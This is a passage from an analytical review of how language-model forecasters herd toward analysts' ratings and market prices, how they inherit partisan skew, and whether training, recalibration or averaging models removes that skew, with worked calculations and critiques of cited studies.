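Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, collected 8,868 analyst reports from Yahoo Finance. Each is about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long and opens with a sentence giving the analyst's rating, such as "We are maintaining our HOLD rating". Hu and Zhao asked models to analyse each report and give their own rating of bullish, neutral or bearish. The models did this with the original report, with the first sentence removed, and with a false rating in place of the real one.

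The table shows how often five of the models agreed with the rating. The last column is calculated from the others.

| | Agreed with analyst, rating hidden | Agreed with analyst, rating shown | Adopted false rating | Minimum effect of false rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 94.6% | 33.5% | 21 points |
| GPT-4 | 89.5% | 95.9% | 48.8% | 38 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.5% | 90.6% | 35.9% | 15 points |
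| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 96.4% | 60.4% | 39 points |
| Gemma 7B | 87.6% | 97.6% | 11.5% | none |

The models hadn't seen the rating, so the high agreement in the first column isn't evidence that they herded toward it. The rest of the report still contained the analyst's arguments, and a reader convinced by them will reach the same conclusion.

The false ratings are better evidence. They always differed from the analyst's real rating, and GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst in only 12.6% of cases when it saw no rating, so its own judgement could have matched the false rating in at most 12.6% of cases. When shown the false rating, it gave that rating in 33.5% of cases, so the label accounts for at least 21 of those percentage points. That minimum may be slightly too high, because GPT-5's results by industry imply that it disagreed with the analyst in 15.3% of cases when the rating was hidden, which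 would reduce the minimum to about 18 points.

Gemma 7B behaved differently. Showing it the true rating raised its agreement with analysts by ten points, but it rarely adopted the false rating, about as often as its own disagreements with analysts would predict. It may have used the rating only when the rest of the report supported it. A model's size had little to do with how often it adopted false ratings.

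Following the rating could be reasonable, because an analyst who wrote a long report may know something that isn't in it. To tell whether it is a mistake, one has to check whether the ratings predicted anything.

### A benchmark where "neutral" wins

Hu and Zhao compared the analysts' ratings with each company's share-price performance over the next 60 trading days, adjusted for overall market movements. They called the best 30% of each year's results bullish, the worst 30% bearish and the middle 40% neutral. The analysts' ratings were right 33.1% of the time. When models could see the ratings, most were right between 32% and 34% of the time.

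A forecaster with no information scores 30% plus one tenth of the share of its answers that are neutral, so always answering "neutral" would have scored about 40%. The analysts rated about 72% of companies bullish, 27% neutral and 0.3% bearish, and guessing at random in those proportions would have scored 32.7%. The analysts scored only 0.4 points higher, which could easily be chance. Their ratings therefore carried almost no information about this target, so moving toward them counts as herding, even though the models couldn't have known the ratings were so uninformative.

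A 60-day return is a harsh test of the ratings, since analysts often have a longer period in mind. The ratings might be more useful over a year.

The same comparison gives reason to doubt a proposed remedy. Hu and Zhao deleted every sentence containing a word marked as strongly subjective in a standard dictionary of opinionated language. They report that this raised the accuracy of most open models by 2 to 4 points compared with removing only the first sentence. Among the private models, GPT-4 rose from 33.9% to 35.9%, but GPT-5 only from 33.6% to 34.2%. The best model after filtering, Yi-1.5-9B, reached 37.7%, still below the score for always answering "neutral".

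A model with no ability to predict returns would gain 2 to 4 points if 20 to 40% of its answers changed from bullish or bearish to neutral. Deleting opinionated sentences could easily cause this shift, because it removes much of the praise that makes a company sound like a good investment. Comparing each model's accuracy with the score expected by chance from its mix of answers would show whether it had learned anything about returns.

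Some of the larger gains are also hard to interpret, because several open models scored 26 to 28% without the rating, below the 30% a model would have scored by always answering "bullish". Chance can't explain that gap across nearly 9,000 reports. Unreadable answers may have been counted as wrong. If so, part of the gain may have come from shorter reports producing fewer unreadable answers.

Filtering out opinionated sentences could still reduce herding even if it doesn't improve accuracy, but it would be a limited defence against partisan skew. A news report with no opinionated language can still favour one party by leaving out facts. Deleting sentences can also remove evidence, because writers often put a fact and their opinion of it in the same sentence.

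### Do models copy market prices?

*Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test using market prices. They asked GPT-5.1 about 856 Kalshi markets on whether a company would use a particular word in its next earnings call. The model read the previous call and recent news, and in some conditions it also saw the market price from a week before the next call.

| Forecast | Brier score |
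|---|---|
| Model without the price | 0.199 |
| Model with the price, no instructions about it | 0.167 |
| Model told to start from the price and update it | 0.147 |
| Market price alone | 0.140 |
| 70% market price, 30% updated forecast | 0.139 |

Seeing the price helped the model a lot, but it would have done better by repeating the price. The best blend gave the model's forecast a weight of about 0.3. This blend equals the price plus 0.3 times the difference between the forecast and the price, so the slope in the herding test is also about 0.3. The last three scores in the table imply a similar slope, 0.27, and a typical distance of 12 points between the forecast and the price. The model therefore moved three to four times as far from the market price as its information justified.

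The instructions also affected the model's accuracy. When the researchers told the model to treat the price as a starting point, its score improved from 0.167 to 0.147 with the same information. A system's developers can therefore use a few sentences of instructions to raise or lower the weight that a model gives to a price.

Alur and colleagues also found that a model can make poor use of a market price. On ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, a model without search scored 0.116 (lower scores are better). Showing it the price improved its score to 0.103, but the price alone scored 0.096. With search, the model beat the price, scoring 0.085 without seeing it and 0.075 with it.

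They also looked for the best blend of their full system and the market, in which the system's weight is again the slope. On liquid markets the weight was 0.33 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.47), so the system's forecasts were too far from the price. On the ForecastBench questions it was 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00). Their method doesn't allow a weight above 1, however, so it couldn't have detected herding. This doesn't matter for liquid markets, where the weight is well below 1, but the ForecastBench result is compatible with a slope above 1. A low slope is also weak evidence about copying if the system hadn't seen the price.

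Other evidence also suggests that models don't simply repeat the market. *TimeSeek* (2026) found correlations between 0.19 and 0.41 between the size of ten models' errors and the size of the market's errors on the same questions. A model that copied the price would have a correlation of 1. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models shown Kalshi data followed prices closely but gave events that went on to happen lower probabilities than the market did, especially when the market was nearly certain. The paper interprets this as caution, but a general tendency to give low probabilities would look the same, because the comparison covers only events that happened.

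The leading forecasting agents may rely on prices more heavily. Murphy's agent receives the market price "as an anchor", and the three leading systems in Murphy's comparison also had the crowd's forecast in their prompts. On 200 market questions, the price had a Brier score of about 0.034 and Murphy's agent about 0.026. None of the four systems beat the price by a statistically significant margin on the market questions it answered. The systems could have mostly copied the price, or they could have added a little information that 200 questions were too few to reveal. Similarly, the 0.994 correlation with prices that Good Judgment found for an older ForecastBench entry shows that the model stayed close to the market, but not whether it had better information.

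### Agents that watch each other

In what economists call an informational cascade, people ignore their own evidence because earlier decisions seem to outweigh it. After a few people have done this, later decisions add no information, so a large crowd can rely on the evidence of its first few members.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) used language models in place of human traders to repeat classic laboratory experiments on herding. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that the models followed their private information 61 to 97% of the time, compared with 46 to 51% for financial professionals in the original experiment. Cascades made up 0 to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the humans'.

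When Hansen and Lee told the models to maximise profit, the models began to join cascades worth joining, though they still missed most of them. They also joined more cascades that lost money. As with market prices, the amount of herding depended on the instructions.

These experiments are simpler than forecasting an election. Each trader gets a clearly labelled private signal, so a model can easily tell its own evidence from other people's. News search results mix the two, because articles report both facts and what other people expect.

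Agents in real markets can make the same trade at about the same time without imitating each other. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes agents that traded a small set of cryptocurrency tokens with real money. In one episode, the agents made 438 sales of a token, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between agents. The study compares this to herding, but a sudden fall in the price could have triggered the sales even if no agent reacted to the others. Although all the agents ran on the same underlying model, about 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods when some agents were buying a token and others were selling it.

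*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that in laboratory markets, language-model agents usually kept prices close to an asset's fundamental value, produced milder bubbles than human traders, and ended with more similar holdings. Agents built on similar models can make similar decisions because their errors are correlated, so agreement alone isn't evidence of herding.

Showing agents each other's written reasoning may be riskier than showing them trades. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) cites experiments in which small biases grew as text passed from one model to the next. A slight partisan lean could therefore grow within a team of forecasting agents, though those experiments didn't measure partisan forecasts. The paper also cites evidence that changing how agents are connected controls herding better than telling them not to herd.

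### How a model inherits a skew

A model with no partisan lean of its own can acquire one from a market. If h is the weight that it gives to the price, then

skew of forecast = (1 − h) × model's own skew + h × market's skew

Suppose the market overstates the Republicans' chances by five points, the model has no skew of its own, and h, the weight it gives the market's forecast, is 0.7. The model's forecasts will then be 3.5 points too favourable to the Republicans, but 1.5 points less favourable to them than the market's. A researcher who compared the model with market prices would wrongly conclude that it leaned toward the Democrats.

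Even a model that doesn't herd, and gives the price exactly the weight its information deserves, passes on the price's lean unless it corrects for it. Herding makes the problem worse by increasing h.

The war in Ukraine is a possible example. A model that simply repeated Polymarket's prices on questions about territory would have inherited the 3.5-point lean toward Russia that Khandoga and colleagues estimated, even if it used no other information about the war.

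Analysts' ratings are also clearly skewed, though toward optimism rather than a party. In Hu and Zhao's data, analysts rated 72% of companies bullish and only 26 of the 8,868 bearish. The exact size of the error is debatable, because a "bullish" rating needn't mean that a company will be in the top 30%. But a model that matches 95% of these ratings will call a company a bad investment almost as rarely as the analysts do. If the analysts were also harsher on companies whose executives belonged to the other party, as Duchin and Lee's results suggest, a model that copied their ratings could pick up that bias.

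A model that relies on a market price can also add its own error to the market's. Le's estimates imply that a political favourite priced at 70% on Kalshi has about an 83% chance. If a model is given that price and outputs a more cautious 65%, its forecast is about 18 points too low, and 13 of those points come from the market's error.

Researchers could measure h with the false-rating method from *Fin-Bias*. They would ask the same election question in two conversations, showing a market price of 40% in one and 60% in the other. If the forecast rises from 45% to 57%, it has moved 12 points for a 20-point change in price, so h is 0.6. Multiplying h by a known market lean gives how much of that lean the model adopts. Researchers can measure h without knowing outcomes, but they would need resolved questions to judge whether 0.6 is too much weight.

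News articles are full of predictions, so a model can adopt other people's forecasts even when the price is hidden. Karkar and Chopra asked a model whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, it answered no with a confidence of 0.85. After reading headlines that such an increase was "likely", it answered yes with a confidence of 0.65, which was wrong. If the outlets in a search tend to exaggerate the effects of one party's policies, a model that relies on their predictions will exaggerate those effects too.

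Market prices can also influence a model through training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats them as the best available estimate of the true probability when it doesn't use outcomes. A model that learns to match prices would also learn their skew, and would keep it even when the prompt contains no price.

As AI systems make more of the trades, copying could also make a market's lean last longer. If models base their forecasts on a price and then trade on those forecasts, their trades will seem to confirm the price. People who see several models agree with the market may treat this as new evidence, although the models all started from the same price. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* cites a theoretical result by Eyster and Rabin that heavy imitation can lead people to settle permanently on a false belief. In a market with a partisan lean, that belief could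 be an exaggerated view of one party's chances that no individual model held at first.

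## Does training remove the skew?

Training has made language models better forecasters, but nobody seems to have measured a model's partisan skew before and after training. Researchers have measured overclaiming, accuracy, calibration and the fairness of written answers. A model can improve on all of these and keep its skew, and some kinds of training could give it a new one.

### Base models and chat models

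Developers release some models both as a base model, which only continues text, and as the chat model that post-training turns it into. Cho and Koshiyama gave their scenarios about exams, shops and the like to eleven such pairs. The models in each pair have the same architecture and learned from the same text, so post-training should account for any difference in their scores.

| | Base | Chat | Change |
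|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
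| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training lowered the scores of all five Qwen models and raised those of all four Llama models. Cho and Koshiyama's score measures only overclaiming, though they describe the change as one in optimism. Qwen3-14B overclaimed by about eight points per question before post-training and hardly at all afterwards. Llama-3.1-70B went from underclaiming by about 1.5 points to overclaiming by six. A lean toward one party cancels out of the score, so these results can't show whether post-training adds or removes such a lean.

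Post-training isn't a reliable cure for overclaiming either. It moved the score closer to zero in five pairs and further away in six.

The two families seem to differ. If five falls and four rises were assigned at random to the nine Qwen and Llama models, there would be a 1 in 126 chance of all the falls going to Qwen. That calculation assumes the models are independent, although models in a family share much of their training. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Qwen's post-training put more weight on truthfulness and Llama's on helpfulness, but they haven't tested this.

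Mistral's base model gave a usable answer only 10.6% of the time, so the Mistral comparison is too incomplete to be strong evidence. The two larger Llama base models gave usable answers 58–63% of the time. Cho and Koshiyama attribute the Llama failures to formatting and say they were unrelated to whether the question was about success or failure.

*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) works around the formatting problem by giving a model a person's answers to many political survey questions and having it predict that person's next answer. With so many examples, even a base model mostly answers "yes" or "no". Researchers could do the same with forecasts by putting a dozen answered questions, balanced between the parties, before each version of a label-swapped question. Giving the same prompts to the base and chat versions of a model would show how post-training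 affects partisan skew.

### Warning the model

Telling a model about its bias is a much simpler intervention. Cho and Koshiyama added a warning to GPT-5.4's instructions that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%, which they report as a drop of 3.6 points. They conclude that the warning removed only about a third of the model's +10.0 score.

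That conclusion doesn't follow, because the mean estimate and the score are different quantities. If the mean covers success and failure questions equally, then

score = 2 × mean − 100

A mean of 49.5% gives a score of −1, not +10, so the two figures can't describe the same answers. A 3.6-point fall in this mean would lower the score by 7.2 points, most of the +10. If the mean covers only the success questions, the score would fall by 3.6 points with the answers to the failure questions unchanged, and would stay the same if those answers rose by 3.6 points.

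A warning also has to specify a direction, which can be wrong. In the pilot runs, GPT-5.4 showed no clear optimism once overclaiming had cancelled out, so the warning may have made a fairly neutral model pessimistic. Partisan warnings carry the same risk. A developer who saw how much models overrated Kamala Harris's popularity in 2024 might have warned them against favouring Democrats. But the forecasts for the 2026 Senate races erred toward the Republicans, so following that warning would have made the error worse.

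### Preference training against herding

Hu and Zhao trained three small models not to herd toward analysts' ratings. They used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model to make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected answer to the same prompt.

The prompt was an analyst's report with its rating and opinions left in. Hu and Zhao generated the rejected answer by having a language model follow the analyst's reasoning. They generated the preferred answer by removing the analyst's opinions, giving the model the rating that the share price later justified, and telling it to find reasoning that led to that rating.

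The table compares the percentage of correct ratings after this training with their earlier results for the same models.

| | Rating shown | First sentence removed | Opinionated sentences removed | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 33.1 | 27.1 | 33.8 | 35.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.4 | 27.5 | 34.9 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.2 |

Preference training gave the best result for each model, but all three still scored below the 40% they would have got by always answering "neutral". A model with no skill could match Qwen3-8B's 38.2% by answering "neutral" 82% of the time and guessing the rest of the time. The preferred answers were neutral more often than the analysts' ratings, so training would have pushed the models toward answering "neutral".

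Hu and Zhao say that the method reduces herding, but after training they report only accuracy. Repeating their false-rating test would have checked the claim directly. If the model still adopted false ratings as often as before, it would be herding just as much, even if it had become more accurate.

Building the preferred answers from known outcomes creates a further risk. Suppose a company's shares fall because of a lawsuit that nobody foresaw. The preferred answer must still argue from the report that the shares were going to fall, so the model learns to treat harmless sentences as warnings. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) similarly warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalise what happened. For the 2024 election, preferred answers built this way would have explained why Donald Trump was bound to win all seven battleground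 states.

Hu and Zhao also don't describe how they separated training reports from test reports. Accuracy below 40% suggests that the models hadn't simply memorised the answers. But even a random split would leak some information, because two reports on the same company a few weeks apart share much of the 60-day period used to determine the correct rating.

### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Training on resolved questions is the most promising of these methods, because the reward depends directly on the probability the model gives. The model writes several forecasts for one question, each with its own reasoning. The trainer scores each forecast against the outcome, usually by its Brier score, and adjusts the model to make the reasoning behind the better forecasts more likely.

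Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and a larger set of generated ones. They trained it on each question only once, in chronological order, because it would have learned the outcomes on a second pass. On 1,265 later questions, its Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.190 when they combined seven runs, while market prices scored 0.151.

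Later projects report similar or larger gains. Lightning Rod Labs, which sells such training, reports that it improved a model's Brier score from 0.253 to 0.199 and cut its calibration error from 19.2% to 6.0% on 251 questions that were still open when the model was tested. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports a 27% improvement in the Brier score. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic describes improving an open model from well below the leading general models to slightly above them.

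The Brier score is proper, so with unlimited data this training would remove a partisan skew along with every other error. With real data, the incentive to remove the skew is tiny. A five-point skew worsens the Brier score by only 0.0025, and only on questions that involve parties. The 12-point tendency to overstate "yes" that Spiro measured in GPT-4o worsens it by 0.0144 on every question. Training can therefore improve the score substantially by correcting overclaiming and hedging while leaving the skew in place.

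Scaling the rewards during training can remove even this small incentive. Suppose a model gives the Democrat 50% in one forecast of an even race and 55% in another. The 55% forecast scores 0.0475 better if the Democrat wins and 0.0525 worse if not, so the 50% forecast scores 0.0025 better on average. But the standard version of GRPO, a widely used training method, divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation. With two forecasts, the better one then always gets +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the margin. Each forecast is better half the time, so training no longer favors the 50% forecast.

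Turtel and colleagues dropped the division because it also encouraged overconfidence. If an event has a 90% chance, a forecast of 100% scores better than one of 90% nine times out of ten. The division makes each of its rare, large losses count no more than each of its frequent, small gains. The share of their model's forecasts below 10% or above 90% was 39.3% with the division and 7.9% without it. Mantic also left out the division.

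### When luck favours one party

Suppose the training questions include 100 even races, and the Democrats happen to win 60. Forecasting 60% for the Democrat in every race would earn the most reward, so training would give a ten-point skew to a model that had none. The standard deviation of the number of wins is five, so luck alone will often produce a skew of about five points, as large as the one that training should remove. This assumes that the races are independent. If they all took place on one night, the skew produced by luck could be much larger.

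Training data often come from a single political period. Mantic's roughly 10,000 questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, which covers one presidential election and most of the first year of one administration. A model trained on such questions could learn to expect Republicans to do better than the evidence suggests. It would have applied the same expectation to the 2026 midterms, when the Senate polls were already too favourable to Republicans. Nobody has shown that Mantic's model learned this, but a single average score wouldn't reveal it.

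Testing a model on questions from the few months after its training questions may not reveal the skew either. Turtel and colleagues tested this way, which protects well against leaked answers. But if one party keeps doing better than expected, a lean toward that party that improved forecasts in training will also improve them in the test.

An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* shows how much luck can affect training. The researcher took arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a probability, so an answer of 60 became an event with a 60% chance. One model's reward depended on the correct number, a second's only on the random outcome, and a third's only on using the right format. The second model did nearly as well as the first in one run, but little better than the third in another run with different random outcomes.

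This is why the researcher used market prices as the target when training on real questions, which risked passing the market's lean on to the model. The main test also measured how close the forecasts were to market prices, so it would have counted an inherited lean as accuracy.

More questions help only if they involve many separate political events. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generated 500 questions a day about what would happen by the following day, such as the highest temperature in Dallas. Eight days of training improved accuracy and calibration in three small models, but eight days contain very few independent political outcomes. The models could also read betting odds, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to use them.

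### Nobody reports errors by party

Several of these studies divide their results by subject, but none seems to report signed errors by party. Han and colleagues found improvements in most subjects, using measures that ignore an error's direction. Lightning Rod Labs gives Brier scores for eight categories, and OpenAI's o3 beat the lab's own model in politics. The newest study, *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), describes a model trained to search for its own evidence. It reports a Brier score of 0.254 on 265 questions, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. That gap is smaller than the amount a five-point skew on every question would add to a Brier score. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than both models.

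Reporting signed errors would take little extra work. Spiro has already averaged signed errors within five subjects, including geopolitics and economics, for models without this training. The only new step would be labeling each question by party.

The effect of training on skew is also much easier to measure than the skew itself, because subtracting a model's signed error before training from its signed error afterwards cancels the outcome. If the changes in individual forecasts have a standard deviation of ten points, about 32 separate contests would be enough to detect an average shift of five points toward one party. Researchers would still need the outcomes to tell whether the shift had made the forecasts fairer.

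### Correcting forecasts afterwards

Developers can also adjust a model's probabilities without changing the model. Alur and colleagues do this to counteract hedging, which they think probably comes from post-training on human ratings. Their correction, called Platt scaling, multiplies the log-odds of each forecast by √3 (about 1.73), so a forecast of 60% becomes 67%. This improved the Brier score of their averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076 on one set of ForecastBench questions.

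The same correction can make a partisan skew worse. In the even race, a forecast of 55% for the Democrat becomes 58.6%, so the skew grows from five points to 8.6. The formula widens small gaps between forecasts in the range of about 24% to 76% and narrows them outside that range. In a safe seat, the gap between forecasts of 90% and 95% shrinks to 1.6 points. The correction therefore increases a skew most in close races, where it is most likely to change the predicted winner.

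Fitting the correction to past outcomes wouldn't solve this if the correction still used only the stated probability. A model might give 55% to both a Democrat whose true chance is 50% and a Republican whose true chance is 60%. It would look calibrated overall, so the fitted correction would leave both forecasts unchanged.

A correction that includes political charge could separate them:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds + c × charge

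Here b corrects hedging, a corrects overclaiming, and c corrects the partisan skew. If the charge is +1 for a Democratic win and −1 for a Republican win, setting c to −0.2, with no correction from a or b, would lower a 55% forecast of a Democratic win to 50% and raise a 55% forecast of a Republican win to 60%.

The difficulty is estimating c, which takes as many independent outcomes as measuring the skew. Even b can be estimated badly when the data come from a different set of questions. Alur and colleagues got 0.1104 with a scaling factor learned from older questions, worse than the 0.1076 they got by fixing it in advance. A value of c learned from one election could easily have the wrong sign in the next.

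### Even-handed answers

AI companies' work on political bias mostly concerns what their models write. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has published a test called Paired Prompts, which gives a model similar requests from opposing political sides and compares how it handles them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses the test's 60 topics and nine kinds of task to generate 3,240 new pairs for training. The training is meant to teach a model what different editorial perspectives look like, so that the label "UNBIASED" in a prompt will produce more even-handed answers.

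Consistency training can change a model's answers a great deal. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3-14B for treating matched subjects, such as gun control and gun rights, the same way, with another model judging the answers. Its score rose from 20.9% to 61.5% for balanced rhetoric and from 51.6% to 95.1% for giving both sides substantial help. The best scores among the leading models they tested were 47.4% and 87.6%, respectively.

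None of this tests probabilities, and a model that gives even-handed answers can still make skewed forecasts. There is some reason to hope that the training would also reduce skew in forecasts, because Phan and colleagues found that it made the model value the lives of different racial groups more equally, even though they hadn't trained it to do so.

Some definitions of neutrality would make forecasts less accurate. Stray, Yang and Luo (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, judge an answer by whether people on both sides approve of it. They collected ratings from 7,434 people and found that the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, while Grok's didn't. Approval from both sides is a sensible goal for an answer about abortion policy. But if the evidence supports an 80% chance that one party will win an election, a forecast of 60% would be wrong even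 if more people approved of it.

The paired approach could work for forecasts if the trainer compared probabilities instead of prose. A model with a five-point skew gives Smith a 55% chance of winning when he is labeled a Democrat and 45% when he is labeled a Republican. A penalty equal to the squared difference would be 0.01 whoever won the election. The model could avoid the penalty by answering 50% to everything, just as a model trained only for balanced rhetoric can learn to hedge or refuse. Phan and colleagues prevented hedging and refusal by also rewarding helpfulness. For forecasts, the trainer could combine the penalty with a Brier score on resolved questions.

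## Does combining forecasts remove the skew?

Averaging models' forecasts cancels errors that differ between the models, but not a lean they share. The skew of a simple average is the average of the models' skews, so if every model overstates the Democrats' chances by five points, the average does too. Combining helps when models lean in opposite directions. In the simulations of South Korea's 2025 presidential election, Qwen3 leaned 6.7 points toward Lee and EXAONE leaned 13.0 points toward Kim, so their average would have leaned only about three points toward Kim.

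### The error of an average

Suppose each model's forecast differs from the true probability by a shared skew b, plus a further error that averages zero over many questions. Let v be the variance of the further error, and r its correlation between any two models. Averaging n models leaves b unchanged, and the variance of the rest becomes

[n × v + n(n − 1) × r × v] ÷ n²

because each of the n models contributes its own variance v, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of models contributes a covariance of r × v. Simplifying this and adding the squared skew gives

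expected squared error = b² + v × [r + (1 − r) ÷ n]

Only the part divided by n shrinks as models are added. Here is the result for a skew of 4 points, a standard deviation of 10 points (so v is 100) and a correlation of 0.6:

| Models averaged | From the skew | From other errors | Total | Skew's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 100 | 116 | 14% |
| 3 | 16 | 73 | 89 | 18% |
| 10 | 16 | 64 | 80 | 20% |
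| Unlimited | 16 | 60 | 76 | 21% |

Averaging forecasts from ten models cuts the squared error by almost a third, but the average is still four points too high for the favoured party. If the models' other errors were uncorrelated, averaging would reduce the total squared error to 26, and the skew would account for 62% of it.

Many systems average repeated runs of one model, but those runs all share the model's skew. Alur and colleagues found that averaging ten runs improved the Brier score on one set of ForecastBench questions from 0.1182 to 0.1140. Asking a language model to weigh up the ten forecasts gave 0.1168, worse than the plain average, because it gave outliers too much weight. Their supervising agent, which searches for evidence on points where the runs differ, reached 0.1125. But if all ten runs lean the same way, they may not differ on any point that would lead the supervisor to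 look for that lean.

### How correlated are the models' errors?

Spiro compares the average correlation between three models' errors, 0.77, with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But the 0.77 includes the effect of chance on the outcomes, so it can't simply replace r in the formula.

The Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions. Luck can account for at most that much error, because the community's score includes the error that even a perfect forecaster with the same information would incur. As a rough correction, subtracting 0.084 from the models' error variances and covariances leaves an average correlation of about 0.5. The correlation that matters for averaging is therefore probably between 0.5 and 0.77, although some models may have memorised outcomes, which makes the estimate less reliable. Averaging even an unlimited number of models would remove only half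 of the variance at a correlation of 0.5, and less than a quarter at 0.77.

Combining forecasts may help less as models improve. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which more capable models had more strongly correlated errors.

Combining forecasts reduces error less when the forecasts' errors are correlated, as they were in forecasts of COVID-19 cases. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) estimates that combining the 28 models in a US forecasting project would have reduced error by 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated. The actual reduction was 34%. Many of the models belonged to a few families whose members made nearly identical errors, with correlations often above 0.95.

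### Crowds of models since 2024

The best-known result in favour of combining models is the "silicon crowd" of 2024. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) describes how Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of 12 language models on 31 questions from a live tournament. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from a crowd of 925 people's. The models couldn't have memorised the answers, because the events hadn't happened yet. But even if all 31 questions had been about parties, they could have reliably detected only a skew of about 25 points or more.

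Later results are more mixed. Douven asked 15 models, without web search, about 94 questions that resolved after their training data ended. The simple average of their forecasts scored 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Every individual model also scored worse than 0.25. A logistic regression that learned a weight for each model from earlier questions scored 0.241.

Nine of the 15 learned weights were negative, so a higher forecast from any of those nine models lowered the combined forecast. Douven reports that a simple formula based on Gemini Pro's forecast minus Claude Haiku's did nearly as well, at 0.243. This formula can't give a probability below 27% or above 73%, so much of its advantage over the simple average may come from staying close to 50%. Subtraction might still reduce skew because it cancels any lean the two models share, along with any correct judgement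 they share. Douven didn't test whether it makes forecasts fairer to the parties.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,121 pairs of forecasters on ForecastBench. A simple average of the two forecasts was at least as accurate as both members in 66% of pairs, and an average with learned weights was at least as accurate in 96%. Adding a third model helped a little, but adding a fourth and fifth did not consistently improve accuracy.

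The 96% is probably too favourable. The main test split related subquestions randomly between training and testing, so the weights could benefit from being fitted to the same events they were tested on. The weights also didn't have to add up to one. If they add up to 0.9, every combined forecast is about a tenth lower than an ordinary weighted average, which corrects some overclaiming without using any differences between the models. Peng and colleagues report that recalibrating individual models can't generally explain their gains, but the gains don't show that the weights corrected a partisan lean. The weights were chosen to minimise the Brier score, which did little to favour weights that would correct one.

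Which models go into the average matters more than how many. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tried every allowed way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination used two forecasts from a model trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out Grok lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where 50% forecasts score zero and perfect ones score 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because the other could replace it. Grok ranked third in accuracy, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. The researchers chose the best combination on the same questions they used to score it and gave no confidence intervals, so the exact values are uncertain.

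Grok's default answers, unlike those of GPT and Gemini, didn't lean liberal in Stray and colleagues' study, but this doesn't show that politics explains why its forecasts differed. Aitchison and colleagues measured only how much the probabilities differed, and questions such as whether Discord would announce a share offering have little to do with party.

Disagreement between models also doesn't guarantee a fairer average. Aitchison and colleagues use a standard identity:

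squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

Suppose three models give the Democrat a 53%, 55% and 57% chance in an even race. Their average squared error is 27.7, and their average squared distance from their mean of 55% is 2.7. The difference, 25, is the squared error of the mean forecast. If the models instead give 45%, 55% and 65%, the two figures are 91.7 and 66.7, and the difference is again 25. Averaging reduces squared error much more in the second case, but the mean forecast is still five points too high.

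Varying the sources may diversify forecasts more than varying the models. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved the results that four commercial search services returned while prediction-market questions were still open, then gave them to models after the questions had closed. When four models read results from the same service, averaging their forecasts did no better than the best single model. Switching the service changed one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the gap between the best and worst models was 0.027. About four in five web pages appeared in only one service's results.

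If a lean comes from one-sided news, averaging forecasts based on different searches could reduce it, much as adding missing Chinese news closed the gap between ChatGPT and DeepSeek on Chinese companies. Averaging would not help if all the services favoured the same outlets. Xu et al. describe related evidence that agents given different documents avoid herding and revise their forecasts more substantively than agents given the same documents. They also report that discussion improves accuracy among different models but not among copies of one model.

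Adding models can also make forecasts worse. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) asked models to rank new ventures, and the best single model did better than a combination of the top three or of all 20.

### Do opposing partisans cancel out?

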